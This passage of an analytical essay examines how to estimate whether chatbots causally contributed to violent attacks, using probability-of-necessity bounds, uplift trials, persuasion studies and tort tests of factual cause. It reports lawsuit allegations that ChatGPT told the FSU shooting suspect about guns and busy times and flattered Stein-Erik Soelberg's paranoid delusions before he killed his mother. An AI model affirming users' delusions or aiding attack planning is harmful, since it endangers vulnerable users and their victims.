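Here s is the chance that the attacker substitutes, p_alt is the chance of the harm if he does, and p_none is the chance of the harm if he doesn't. The marginal contribution is p1 − p0.

In a first example, again with invented numbers, p1 is 0.60, s is 0.8, p_alt is 0.55 and p_none is 0.30. Then p0 is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.50, and the marginal contribution is 10 percentage points. The 0.55 can itself be a weighted average. For instance, the attacker might have a 50% chance of turning to the search engine in the table above and a 30% chance of turning to the rival chatbot, which gives (0.5 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.60) / 0.8, or 0.55.

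People who would have looked elsewhere are probably more determined than people who wouldn't, so p_none should describe the less determined group. An analyst who uses an average for all attackers will set p_none too high and underestimate the chatbot's contribution.

The marginal contribution compares the attacker's chances of success with and without the system, as they stood before the event. A bereaved family wants to know whether this attack, which succeeded with the system's help, would have failed without it. The probability that it would have failed is called the probability of necessity, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 1999. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows how far data can narrow down this probability.

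We can see where their limits come from by picturing a large group of people in the attacker's position, each with a fixed outcome with the help and a fixed outcome without it. The share who would succeed either way is A, the share who would succeed only with the help is H, and the share who would succeed only without it (because the chatbot misleads them, say) is D. The rest would fail either way. The success rate is therefore p1 = A + H with the help and p0 = A + D without it. The probability of necessity is the proportion of those who succeed with the help who needed it, which is H / p1.

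The data give p1 and p0 but not H. Still, A can't be larger than p0, so H must be at least p1 − p0. Everyone in H would have failed without the help, so H can't be larger than 1 − p0 either. Dividing by p1 gives the bounds:

(p1 − p0) / p1 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − p0) / p1

A negative lower bound counts as 0, and an upper bound above 1 counts as 1.

If the help never prevents the harm, D is zero and the lower bound is exact. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention". The 20% figure in the earlier example of 100 would-be attackers depends on it. The assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because they make mistakes and sometimes talk people out of their plans. Dropping the assumption raises the estimate, because H equals p1 − p0 + D. For given values of p1 and p0, the more people the chatbot would have hindered, the more of the successful attackers must have needed it.

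In the first illustration, 60 of every 100 such people succeed with the help and 50 would succeed without it. At least ten of the 60 (17%) needed the help, and at most 50 (83%) did, because only 50 would have failed without it. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the chatbot probably made a difference. The 17% is the answer only if the chatbot never hinders anyone, so the company's lawyer would be wrong to present it without first defending that assumption.

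In the second illustration, p1 is still 0.60 and p_alt is still 0.55, but the attacker had few other sources and little persistence, so s is 0.2 and p_none is 0.10. Then p0 is 0.11 + 0.08, or 0.19, and the marginal contribution is 41 percentage points. The probability of necessity is between 68% and 100%. The chatbot probably made the difference here, even though the substitute would have been almost as good if he had used it.

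The next table varies s and leaves p1 and p_alt alone.

| Chance of substitution (s) | Probability of necessity if p_none is 0.30 | Probability of necessity if p_none is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 0.2 | 42% to 100% | 68% to 100% |
| 0.4 | 33% to 100% | 53% to 100% |
| 0.6 | 25% to 92% | 38% to 100% |
| 0.8 | 17% to 83% | 23% to 90% |
| 1 | 8% to 75% | 8% to 75% |

In the right-hand column, each ten-point rise in s reduces the lower bound of the range by 7.5 points. The lower bound is above 50% only when s is below about 44%. In the middle column, it is never above 50%. An expert who testifies that the attacker would "probably" have found the information elsewhere might mean 60% or 95%. In the right-hand column, the lower bound is 38% if s is 60% and 12% if s is 95%, so a court should ask which the expert means.

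### Where the numbers can mislead

The bounds assume no confounding, meaning that people who got the help and people who didn't would have been equally likely to cause the harm if neither group had got it, and also if both had. This assumption often fails when people choose whether to seek help. Determined attackers may be more likely both to consult a chatbot and to succeed, in which case comparing users with non-users exaggerates what the chatbot added. The comparison can also understate it, since some non-users may have skipped the chatbot because they had an expert friend to help them.

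A randomized trial removes this problem for the people in the trial, but its results can still mislead about people who chose for themselves. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a man who died after choosing to take a painkiller. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned the drug died, compared with 14 of those assigned to go without. The simple formula gives (16 − 14) / 16, or a 12.5% chance that he would have survived without the drug.

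Outside the trial, half the patients chose the drug. Of every 2,000 patients, two of the 1,000 who took it died, and 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it died. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 who avoided it and died account for all of those deaths, so the two who took it and died would have lived without it. The probability of necessity is therefore 100%.

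Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived these numbers, and real data on chatbots won't be so neat. The example still matters because attackers choose to use chatbots, whereas volunteers in an experiment use them because a researcher asks them to. Experiments can help estimate p1 and p0, as the next section describes, but applying those estimates to the attacker requires arguing that the attacker resembled the volunteers.

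The formulas above cover only harms that either happen or don't, but attacks also vary in their number of victims. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) proved the tightest possible bounds for causes and outcomes with any number of levels, and they mention legal attribution as one use. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how knowing part of the causal structure can narrow the range. For an attack, this might include evidence that a piece of advice could have worked only through a purchase the attacker never made. Neither paper helps with the main difficulty, which is that nobody has good data for s.

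### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, who has pleaded not guilty. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026) counts five people seriously wounded, while *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) counts six. Florida's suit against OpenAI also cites the shooting, according to *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Florida Phoenix, 2026).

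Joshi alleges that Ikner had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT over several months. By her account, it identified guns from photographs he uploaded, explained how to use them, told him when the student union was busiest, and described what makes a shooting national news. She also alleges that it flattered him, fed his delusions and emboldened him, and that it never passed the conversations to a human reviewer.

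OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Martin that ChatGPT gave factual answers with "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and did not encourage harmful activity. The first claim is about whether Ikner could have found the same information elsewhere. It should be assessed separately from the second, which is about whether ChatGPT encouraged harm. Law360 reported that OpenAI also argued in court that it could not have known Ikner's plans, which doesn't depend on either claim.

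The defence that the information was publicly available is fairly strong for the guns. Manufacturers publish manuals for common models, and there are many videos about them online. Ikner also had the guns, which Joshi alleges he got from his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. He may have already known the answers or had someone at home to ask, though asking a deputy would have been risky.

Joshi alleges that some of this help came while he sat in his car beside the student union, moments before he began. A refusal then would have left him only minutes to find another source without changing his plan. That lowers s, but only a little, because a phone that can run ChatGPT can also play a video. A bigger problem for her case is that the last help she describes concerned a shotgun that then failed to fire. According to the complaint, he went back for a pistol and shot his victims with that. He killed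 no one with the shotgun, and the time he spent on it may even have delayed him, so ChatGPT's earlier answers about the pistol matter more.

The answer about busy times probably added little, since a student could learn when his own student union fills up by going there for lunch. The attack began just before noon on a weekday, which fits both the answer and what an ordinary student would know. Investigators could look for earlier visits, class timetables, or messages about meeting friends there.

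The answer depends heavily on which harm is being assessed. If the system moved the attack by an hour, the number of deaths might have been much the same, and a policymaker would record almost no contribution. But Joshi's suit concerns the death of Chabba, who worked for a catering company and did not study or live on campus. An hour earlier or later, he might have been somewhere else. By the same reasoning, a long wait at a traffic light could also have saved him, which is one reason the law requires more than the but-for test.

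OpenAI's defence is weaker for the question about news coverage. The facts behind the answer were public, but a search would probably have returned many articles and no direct answer. Joshi alleges that Ikner wanted national attention. If so, the answer could have influenced how many people he tried to shoot without affecting whether he attacked. To estimate that effect, an investigator would need to know what he had planned before he asked.

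The fact that the information was public is irrelevant to the alleged encouragement. On that question, the complaint itself contains some evidence in OpenAI's favor. ChatGPT advised Ikner to see a therapist and twice gave him details of a suicide hotline. Joshi replies in effect that these were rare exceptions in months of supportive chat. Florida investigators have the logs and could check this by comparing how Ikner wrote about violence before and after the exchanges she cites.

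On the facts alleged so far, the information claims look closer to the first illustration than to the second. Substitutes were plentiful and Ikner already had the guns, so s and p_none were probably both high. High values suggest that the information made only a small marginal contribution, but as the first illustration showed, they can't prove that the attack would have happened without ChatGPT. The encouragement could have contributed more than the information, or nothing, and the published excerpts are too selective to tell which.

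### The Soelberg killings

Stein-Erik Soelberg was a 56-year-old former technology worker who lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. Before he killed her and himself in August 2025, he posted several hours of videos showing his conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’ that led former* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reported that in those videos the chatbot told him he wasn't mentally ill and had a divine purpose. The chatbot also affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him.

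Soelberg could have looked up almost none of this, so the useful baseline is the same chatbot expressing doubt about his suspicions. This is easier to picture than most counterfactuals because OpenAI soon released something like it. Soelberg used GPT-4o, which Adams's estate calls sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI replaced it that same month with GPT-5, which it had designed partly to reduce that behaviour. If OpenAI preserved GPT-4o and the settings he used, researchers could give both versions his recorded messages and compare the replies. They still wouldn't know what Soelberg would have done after reading different replies.

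Substitution is still possible, but in a different form. He might have rejected a sceptical chatbot and found an agreeable one, or used a search engine to find a forum for people who believe that someone is watching them. The people there would have known nothing about his mother, though, and few would have been available at every hour of the night. The value of s therefore depends on how actively he was looking for agreement, which his earlier messages and browsing might show.

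Soelberg's condition before the chats affects p_none. His estate is suing OpenAI separately from his mother's estate. *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, a summary of his estate's complaint by its law firm, Hagens Berman, describes a normal life until 2018 and then a decline in his mental health, a divorce and heavy drinking. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT at first confirmed suspicions he already had and later introduced new delusions. If the full chats confirm this, the later suggestions are better evidence that ChatGPT contributed, because he might never have thought of those ideas himself. An analyst could test this by recording, for each belief, whether Soelberg or ChatGPT mentioned it first.

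Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, alleges that the deaths would not have occurred "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. She also calls him "more than ready to believe" what it told him, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Both statements can be true. Lyons can argue that a man so ready to believe may have needed only a little encouragement, and OpenAI can argue that he may easily have found it elsewhere. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims in such cases to depend on causation.

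The illustrations with p1 at 0.60 don't fit this case because they describe someone already close to acting. The alleged encouragement of Soelberg went on for months, and very few people kill anyone, even among those with severe delusions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that his chance of killing his mother was 0.2% with the chatbot's encouragement and 0.1% without it. The marginal contribution would be only 0.1 percentage points, but the probability of necessity would be at least 50% because the encouragement would have doubled the risk. The upper bound would be 100%, which wouldn't help a court narrow the estimate.

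When a harm is this rare, the result depends almost entirely on the ratio between two tiny probabilities, and nobody can estimate either one well for one man. If the chance without encouragement was 0.05%, the lower bound rises to 75%, and if it was 0.18%, the bound falls to 10%. No psychiatrist could reliably tell those cases apart. Evidence about the sequence of his beliefs is likely to be more persuasive than any such estimate, but much of that evidence is still missing. Collins and colleagues reported that the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself, and Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI has declined to hand over the rest.

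## What trials and population studies add

Nobody could say how likely Soelberg was to kill his mother with the chatbot's encouragement or without it. Researchers can estimate such likelihoods for groups by counting how often something happens among people who had a chatbot's help and among people who didn't. Applying the result to one attacker requires a further inference, and courts have argued over that kind of inference for decades in cases about drugs and chemicals.

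### General and specific causation

General causation is whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused a particular person's harm. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, explains that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, addresses general causation. A court could accept that agreeable chatbots sometimes feed delusions and still find that ChatGPT did not feed Soelberg's.

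Relative risk is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among similar people who weren't exposed. Suppose 20 in every million users of a chatbot commit a violent attack, compared with 10 in every million similar non-users. The relative risk is 2. If the chatbot causes the whole difference and never prevents an attack, 10 of the 20 attacks would have happened anyway, so there is a 50% chance that any one of the 20 wouldn't have happened without the chatbot.

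In general that chance is (RR − 1) / RR, where RR is the relative risk. Epidemiologists call this the attributable fraction among the exposed, and it equals the lower bound on the probability of necessity in the previous section. It exceeds 50% when RR exceeds 2, which is why lawyers often equate a relative risk above 2 with "more likely than not".

American courts have not all treated the threshold the same way. According to Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a list of decisions on a lawyer's blog, a federal court in New York excluded expert testimony in 2001 and noted that epidemiological evidence had to show a relative risk above 2 to be sufficient. A federal appeals court discussed the same requirement in 2005 without deciding whether to adopt it.

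A high relative risk may reflect confounding, for instance if lonely or angry people both use chatbots more and commit more attacks.

Relative risk can also miss a change in timing. Imagine 100 men who would each have attacked next year, and a chatbot that brings every attack forward by six months. Over two years there are 100 attacks with the chatbot and 100 without it, so the relative risk is 1, even though the chatbot changed the date of every attack and probably who some of the victims were. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can calculate relative risks for separate periods after the first exposure. That would show an excess in the early months. But as the epidemiologist Sander Greenland argued in 1999, the size of an excess doesn't by itself show how many cases the exposure hastened.

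The average can also be wrong for the person in court. Suppose all users start with the same risk, and a chatbot triples it for one in ten and doesn't change it for the rest. The average relative risk is then only 1.2. A court using that figure would put the chance that the chatbot made the difference at 17%, but for a susceptible user it is 67%. Goldberg (2014), writing about British courts, discusses refining such statistics with the person's own risk factors. For an attacker, these might include earlier psychosis or the number of hours a day he spent chatting, but a court could use them only if someone had studied enough people like him.

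No published study seems to give a relative risk for chatbot use and violent attacks, so courts can't yet apply the threshold to these cases. Research on related subjects gives some idea of whether the figure is likely to be close to 1 or well above it.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial compares people's performance on a task with and without AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with very little laboratory experience over eight weeks, on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots.) The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the leading chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. They didn't teach either group how to do the tasks.

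In the chatbot group, 5.2% of participants (four people) finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group. Forecasters in a companion study had predicted 27% for the chatbot group and 12% for the internet group. There were good reasons to expect a large effect. One OpenAI model had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI.

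Because there were so few successes, the relative risk of 0.79 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.24 to 2.62. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that chatbots multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Lawyers for either side could cite even the pooled result, because its range includes both no effect and more than a doubling.

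Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks and found that the novices' poor results were partly due to bad advice. Many people had attributed those results to a lack of hands-on skill, which no chatbot could supply. In one task, 56 people in the chatbot group had apparently chosen the right materials, but only 12 succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, although they may also have been the more capable participants.

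Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore a better guide to the help available at the time of the Florida State University shooting in April 2025 than to what an attacker could get now.

Chatbots made a much bigger difference when the whole task took place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that many novices didn't know how to use them well.

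*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials. Amazon and an outside firm had 527 non-experts write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased AI model and others with a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were written with the model. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale. They found a material improvement in the radiological plans but not in the other three kinds. Amazon then added safeguards and reported that the model no longer crossed the threshold.

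In each of the four fields, experts rated between 19% and 69% of the AI-assisted work as reflecting expert-level instruction. A chatbot can therefore give impressive answers without improving much on what the same people would have managed with a search engine. Someone reading an attacker's chats can judge the quality of the answers, but can't see from them how much the chatbot improved on a search engine. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades measure only what experts thought would work.

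### What carries over to a shooting or a bombing

Bombings resemble these trials more than shootings do, because someone building a device has to turn instructions into physical work, and a novice can fail at that even after reading a correct answer. The gap between Zhang's results and Hong's suggests that an investigator should be wary of assuming that a good answer in the log led to a working device. The gap is probably a different size for bombings, because producing a virus is harder than most of what bombers attempt. If most people can manage a task with a search engine, a chatbot can't raise the success rate much.

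A shooting requires a weapon, a place and the willingness to kill, but often little technical skill. None of the trials measured whether a chatbot made anyone more willing to kill. The researchers also supplied the materials or a fictional budget. Joshi alleges that Ikner got his guns from his stepmother, and an experiment that gives everyone the equipment can't help estimate the effect of such access.

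People in Hong's internet group had no chatbots, so the result estimates the effect of removing every chatbot and would probably overstate the effect of one company's refusal. The rules also barred participants from asking another person for help, which a real attacker might have done or been too afraid to do. Participants were paid for turning up, whereas an attacker who gets stuck can give up.

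Researchers could use harmless tasks to gather evidence on some of the disputed facts. For example, they could ask students to find out when a building on an unfamiliar campus is busiest, give a randomly chosen half of them a chatbot, and record how many succeed and how long they take. The results would not apply to a student who already knew the building, but they would be better evidence on substitution than an expert's guess that the information was "easily available".

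### Encouragement and persuasion

The best experiments on whether AI can change minds concern politics and charity. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed almost 19,000 conversations in which an AI or a human tried to persuade someone (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In one experiment, the human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. Compared with an unrelated chat, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by about 13.

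In another experiment, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. This is better evidence than a survey answer because the money was real, though giving away pennies costs people very little.

When the researchers asked the same people about the policies five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. A persuasive conversation is therefore easier to connect to an attack the next day than to one the following year, unless the conversations continued, as they allegedly did for months in Soelberg's case.

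Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested less direct influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, one that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out people's views are), or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

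A chatbot that slips an opinion into unrelated chats evidently has little effect. But the complaints describe almost the reverse, in which users kept raising the same subject and the chatbot agreed with them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a study closer to this, in which researchers told an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's existing views. The AI made people less confident of their views for up to 21 days, but the study found no sign that it could make them more confident.

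Taken alone, this result favours the companies. But *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI told to promote a conspiracy theory substantially raised belief in it among people who had been uncertain. It may be hard to strengthen a belief that someone already holds firmly and easier to give them a new one. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT did both. On this evidence, it would more plausibly have had a large effect by introducing new delusions than by strengthening existing ones. However, Costello and colleagues had told the AI that it could lie, and a later correction reversed the effect. Few participants in any of these experiments are likely to have been psychotic.

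Changing an opinion, such as moving someone from 45 to 58 on a scale of support for a housing policy, is very different from causing violence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large effects found in studies haven't appeared even in ordinary politics. But a small average effect could still matter for violence.

Suppose, for illustration, that willingness to attack follows a bell curve and that only people more than four standard deviations above average attack, which is about three in 100,000. Small shifts would then have large proportional effects. Moving everyone up by 0.034 standard deviations would produce 15% more attackers, and a shift of 0.36 would produce more than four times as many. But nobody knows whether willingness to attack follows such a curve, or whether a chatbot that shifts opinions on the economy shifts willingness to attack at all. An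 expert who derived a relative risk for violence from these experiments would therefore be guessing.

### Evidence from restricting means

Other researchers have studied what people do when a method of killing becomes harder to get. Much of their evidence concerns suicide, and it contradicts the common assumption that a determined person will always find another way.

British homes once used coal gas, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. In the 1960s and 1970s suppliers replaced it with gas that contained almost none. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew (1988) found that suicides by domestic gas in England and Wales fell from 2,368 in 1963 to 23 in 1975, while suicides of all kinds fell from 5,714 to 3,693. Suicides by other methods therefore rose by only 324, about one-seventh of the fall in gas suicides.

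That ratio is a crude estimate of substitution because other things changed. Better emergency medicine or treatment for depression may have been reducing suicides by other methods, in which case the totals understate how many people switched. David Gunnell and colleagues (2000) reanalysed the figures by age and sex and found more switching among younger people, many of whom took overdoses instead. Few researchers now doubt that the change in the gas supply saved lives, but they still disagree about how many.

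The Israeli army made a smaller change in 2006, when it stopped many soldiers from taking their weapons home at weekends. Gad Lubin and colleagues (2010) reported that the suicide rate then fell by 40%, mostly because fewer soldiers shot themselves at weekends. Weekday suicides did not change significantly. They should have risen if soldiers had been waiting until they were back on base.

The numbers were small, however, and in the same year the army began a broader prevention programme that trained commanders to recognize warning signs and encouraged soldiers to seek help. Leah Shelef and colleagues (2016) found that suicide fell by more than half under the whole programme, and the weapons rule can't account for all of that fall.

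In homicide, the main dispute is about what happens when an attacker switches weapons. Marvin Wolfgang argued in 1958, from a study of killings in Philadelphia, that removing guns would have prevented few of them because the killers would have used something else. Franklin Zimring replied in 1968 with police records from Chicago, where attacks with guns were about five times as likely to kill as attacks with knives. Even if every attacker had switched to a knife, many victims would have survived. In the previous section's terms, the harm would be smaller even if s were 100%, because p_alt is lower than p1.

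Critics such as Gary Kleck answer that people who choose guns may be more intent on killing. Anthony Braga and Philip Cook (2018) partly addressed this objection by comparing Boston shootings involving guns of different calibres. Shootings with larger-calibre guns were more often fatal, although the number and location of the wounds were similar. They estimated that gun homicides would have been about 40% lower if all the attackers had used small-calibre guns.

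Mass shootings are closest to the attacks in the chatbot lawsuits, but they are too rare for population studies to show much. Simon Chapman and colleagues (2016) counted 13 in Australia from 1979 to 1996, when the country tightened its gun laws, and none from then until May 2016. New Zealand kept many of the guns that Australia banned. It also went more than a decade without a mass shooting, as Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker pointed out in 2011, but a gunman killed 51 people in Christchurch in 2019.

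Together these studies are good evidence against assuming s is close to 100%, but they don't justify a low s for a chatbot's answers. Many people who attempt suicide are in a crisis that passes, whereas some attackers plan for months. Replacing a lethal gas supply or an army rifle is also much harder than opening a second chatbot. The coal-gas figures are most relevant where the attacker acted in a crisis and the chatbot gave him something he couldn't easily get elsewhere, and least relevant to a patient planner who asked for public facts.

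### The policymaker's calculation

If half of adults use chatbots, about half of attackers will have used one even if chatbots have no effect on violence. The share would probably be higher, because attackers are disproportionately young men and young people tend to use chatbots more. Investigators can therefore expect to find chatbots on many attackers' phones, just as they find search engines.

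Questions about weapons or targets are different because few ordinary users ask them. Even so, they may be a result of planning an attack. People who have decided to attack will look for information somewhere, so they would ask such questions more often than other people even if the answers never helped them.

To see how many attacks chatbots might account for, suppose there would be 100 attacks a year without them, 50 by people who would have been users and 50 by people who wouldn't. If chatbots double the users' risk, the users commit 100 attacks and the total is 150. The extra 50 are a third of the total. With a relative risk of 1.2 the users commit 60, the total is 110, and the extra ten are 9% of it. This share is called the population attributable fraction. If e is the proportion of people who use chatbots, the formula is:

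e × (RR − 1) / (1 + e × (RR − 1))

The table shows the results for several relative risks when half the population uses chatbots. All the relative risks are illustrations.

| Relative risk | Share of attackers who used a chatbot | Chance that a user's attack needed it | Share of all attacks due to chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 17% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 33% | 20% |
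| 2 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 67% | 50% |

The third column assumes that chatbots never prevent attacks or bring them forward. If they prevent some, the last column is their net effect.

If the relative risk were 1.2, removing the effect would prevent one attack in 11, but the effect would be very hard to detect. Chatbot users would make up 55% of attackers, compared with 50% if chatbots had no effect. A researcher would need records on almost 1,000 attackers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Policymakers will probably have to decide before anyone has that many records.

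### Why incident databases can't supply the relative risk

Databases of harms involving AI, such as the AI Incident Database, are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur. But calculating a relative risk requires four numbers: users who attacked, users who didn't, non-users who attacked and non-users who didn't. A database of AI incidents includes only some of the first group. Assuming again that half the population uses chatbots, a list of 60 attackers who used them is consistent with a relative risk of 1.2 if 50 non-users also attacked, or 1 if 60 did.

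The count is also an unreliable measure of change. It will rise as more people use chatbots, even if each user's risk stays the same, and it will also rise if police start routinely searching for chats. Journalists are more likely to report a chatbot's involvement than a library book's. A database also omits people who told a chatbot about a planned attack and changed their minds after its reply, so it can't show whether chatbots prevent more attacks than they cause.

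A case-control study would be better. Researchers would compare how attackers and similar people from the same places who hadn't attacked anyone had used chatbots beforehand. Because attacks are rare, the ratio of the odds of chatbot use in the two groups is close to the relative risk. Suppose that 60 of 100 attackers and 50 of 100 other people had used a chatbot. The odds ratio is (60/40) / (50/50), or 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.86 to 2.6.

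Even 100 attackers would therefore be too few to establish whether chatbots had any effect. The researchers would also need private chats from people who had done nothing wrong, collected in the same way as the attackers'. If police searched the attackers' devices but the other people only answered a questionnaire, the attackers would seem to have used chatbots more.

### Removing help from one provider or from all

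The population attributable fraction estimates the share of attacks that would not have happened if nobody had a chatbot's help. A rule for one company would usually prevent fewer. In the example with 150 attacks, 50 of them due to chatbots, suppose one company's chatbot accounts for 30 of the 50. If it refuses all the relevant requests but 80% of the affected users get equally good help from a rival, the refusals prevent six attacks, or 4% of the total. Refusals by every provider could prevent up to 50 attacks, or 33%, minus any that people could still carry out with help from downloadable models.

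The six attacks in the example still involve real victims, and a second company's refusal would prevent more attacks than the first's if it left users without a convenient alternative. The coal-gas figures reflect something closer to a refusal by every provider, because suppliers changed the gas in whole districts and a person in crisis couldn't get the old kind from another supplier.

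## Applying the legal tests of factual cause

If an attacker can switch to a rival chatbot, one company's refusal is less effective, and it is also harder for a court to hold that company liable. How much harder depends on which test of factual cause the court uses. The tests give the same result for most accidents but can give different results when one source supplied the help and others would have supplied it too.

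In an invented case, a man planning an attack lacks one piece of information and can't go ahead without it. On Friday evening he asks a chatbot called Alder, which tells him. If Alder had refused, he would have asked a rival called Birch and got the same answer a minute later. If Birch had also refused, he would have found the answer on a public web page by midnight. On Saturday he kills a woman, and her family sues the company that runs Alder. The example assumes that answering him was negligent and that the court is certain of all these facts, including what he would have done. No real court is that certain, but the assumption means that any difference in the results must come from the tests.

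### The but-for test

American courts often follow the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of injury law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 26, conduct is a factual cause "when the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct". The family loses under this test because the same woman would have died on the same Saturday without Alder's answer.

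Under the Institute's comments on the section, other causes, whether innocent or wrongful, don't defeat a claim if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The killer's decision and his weapon were causes of the death, so pointing to them doesn't help the company at this stage. Oddly, the company wins by pointing to Birch and the web page, which contributed nothing to the death.

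The defence also depends on how good the substitutes were. Suppose Birch would have refused, and the attacker would not have found the page until Sunday, when the woman was away. Alder's answer would then be a but-for cause of her death, even if the attacker would have killed somebody else on Sunday instead. It would also be a cause under all the other tests below.

### When both chatbots answered

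The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire the railway had started merged with another and burned the plaintiff's property. If either fire alone would have burned it, neither was necessary, and under the test two careless people could both escape liability by blaming each other. The Minnesota court held the railway liable anyway, and the case has stood for that rule for generations, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions*.

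Section 27 of the Restatement, as reproduced in Open Casebook, adopts the same rule. If "multiple acts occur" and each alone would have been a factual cause of the same harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. In the invented case, Birch never answered, so only one such act occurred and section 27 doesn't help the family.

Suppose instead that he asked both chatbots on Friday, both answered, and no web page had the information. Neither answer was necessary, but both are factual causes under section 27. Lawyers call this duplicative causation. The original version is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the harm before an alternative can.

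In both versions, Alder did the same thing and the killer could have managed without it. Yet the family can establish factual cause only if he happened to type the question twice. That is hard to defend as fair, but the practical argument for it is that a court can check whether Birch answered and can only guess whether it would have.

If the web page is added back to the example, even section 27 may not treat either answer as a factual cause. It applies only if each answer would have passed section 26 without the other, and neither would have if the attacker could have used the page instead. A court might refuse to read the section so literally, but a company's lawyer would argue for that reading.

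Sebok (2024) reads section 27 as firmly endorsing *Anderson*. In *Damages*, Sebok explains that under a newer section on remedies, two wrongdoers whose acts simultaneously cause a harm are both liable for all or part of the damages. If Birch's answer was also negligent, the family could seek damages from both companies.

Liability is more controversial when the second cause is innocent. In 1927 Wisconsin's highest court suggested that a railway might escape liability if its fire had merged with a much larger natural one. A public web page that the attacker also read before the attack would correspond to the natural fire.

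### California's substantial-factor test

Many of the suits against OpenAI are in California, where jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The Supreme Court of California settled on that test in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old boy, Damechie Mitchell, who drowned on a lake trip with a friend's family. The jury found the family negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. The judges disapproved the instruction that the jury had received because they thought it could lead jurors to choose whichever cause was closest to the harm in time or space. They cited a study in which 23% of people misunderstood the term.

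That kind of mistake would help a chatbot company, because the closest cause of a shooting is always the person who fired. Judges now tell jurors that a substantial factor is one that "a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm", and that it must be more than remote or trivial. Many reasonable people would think Alder's answer met that test.

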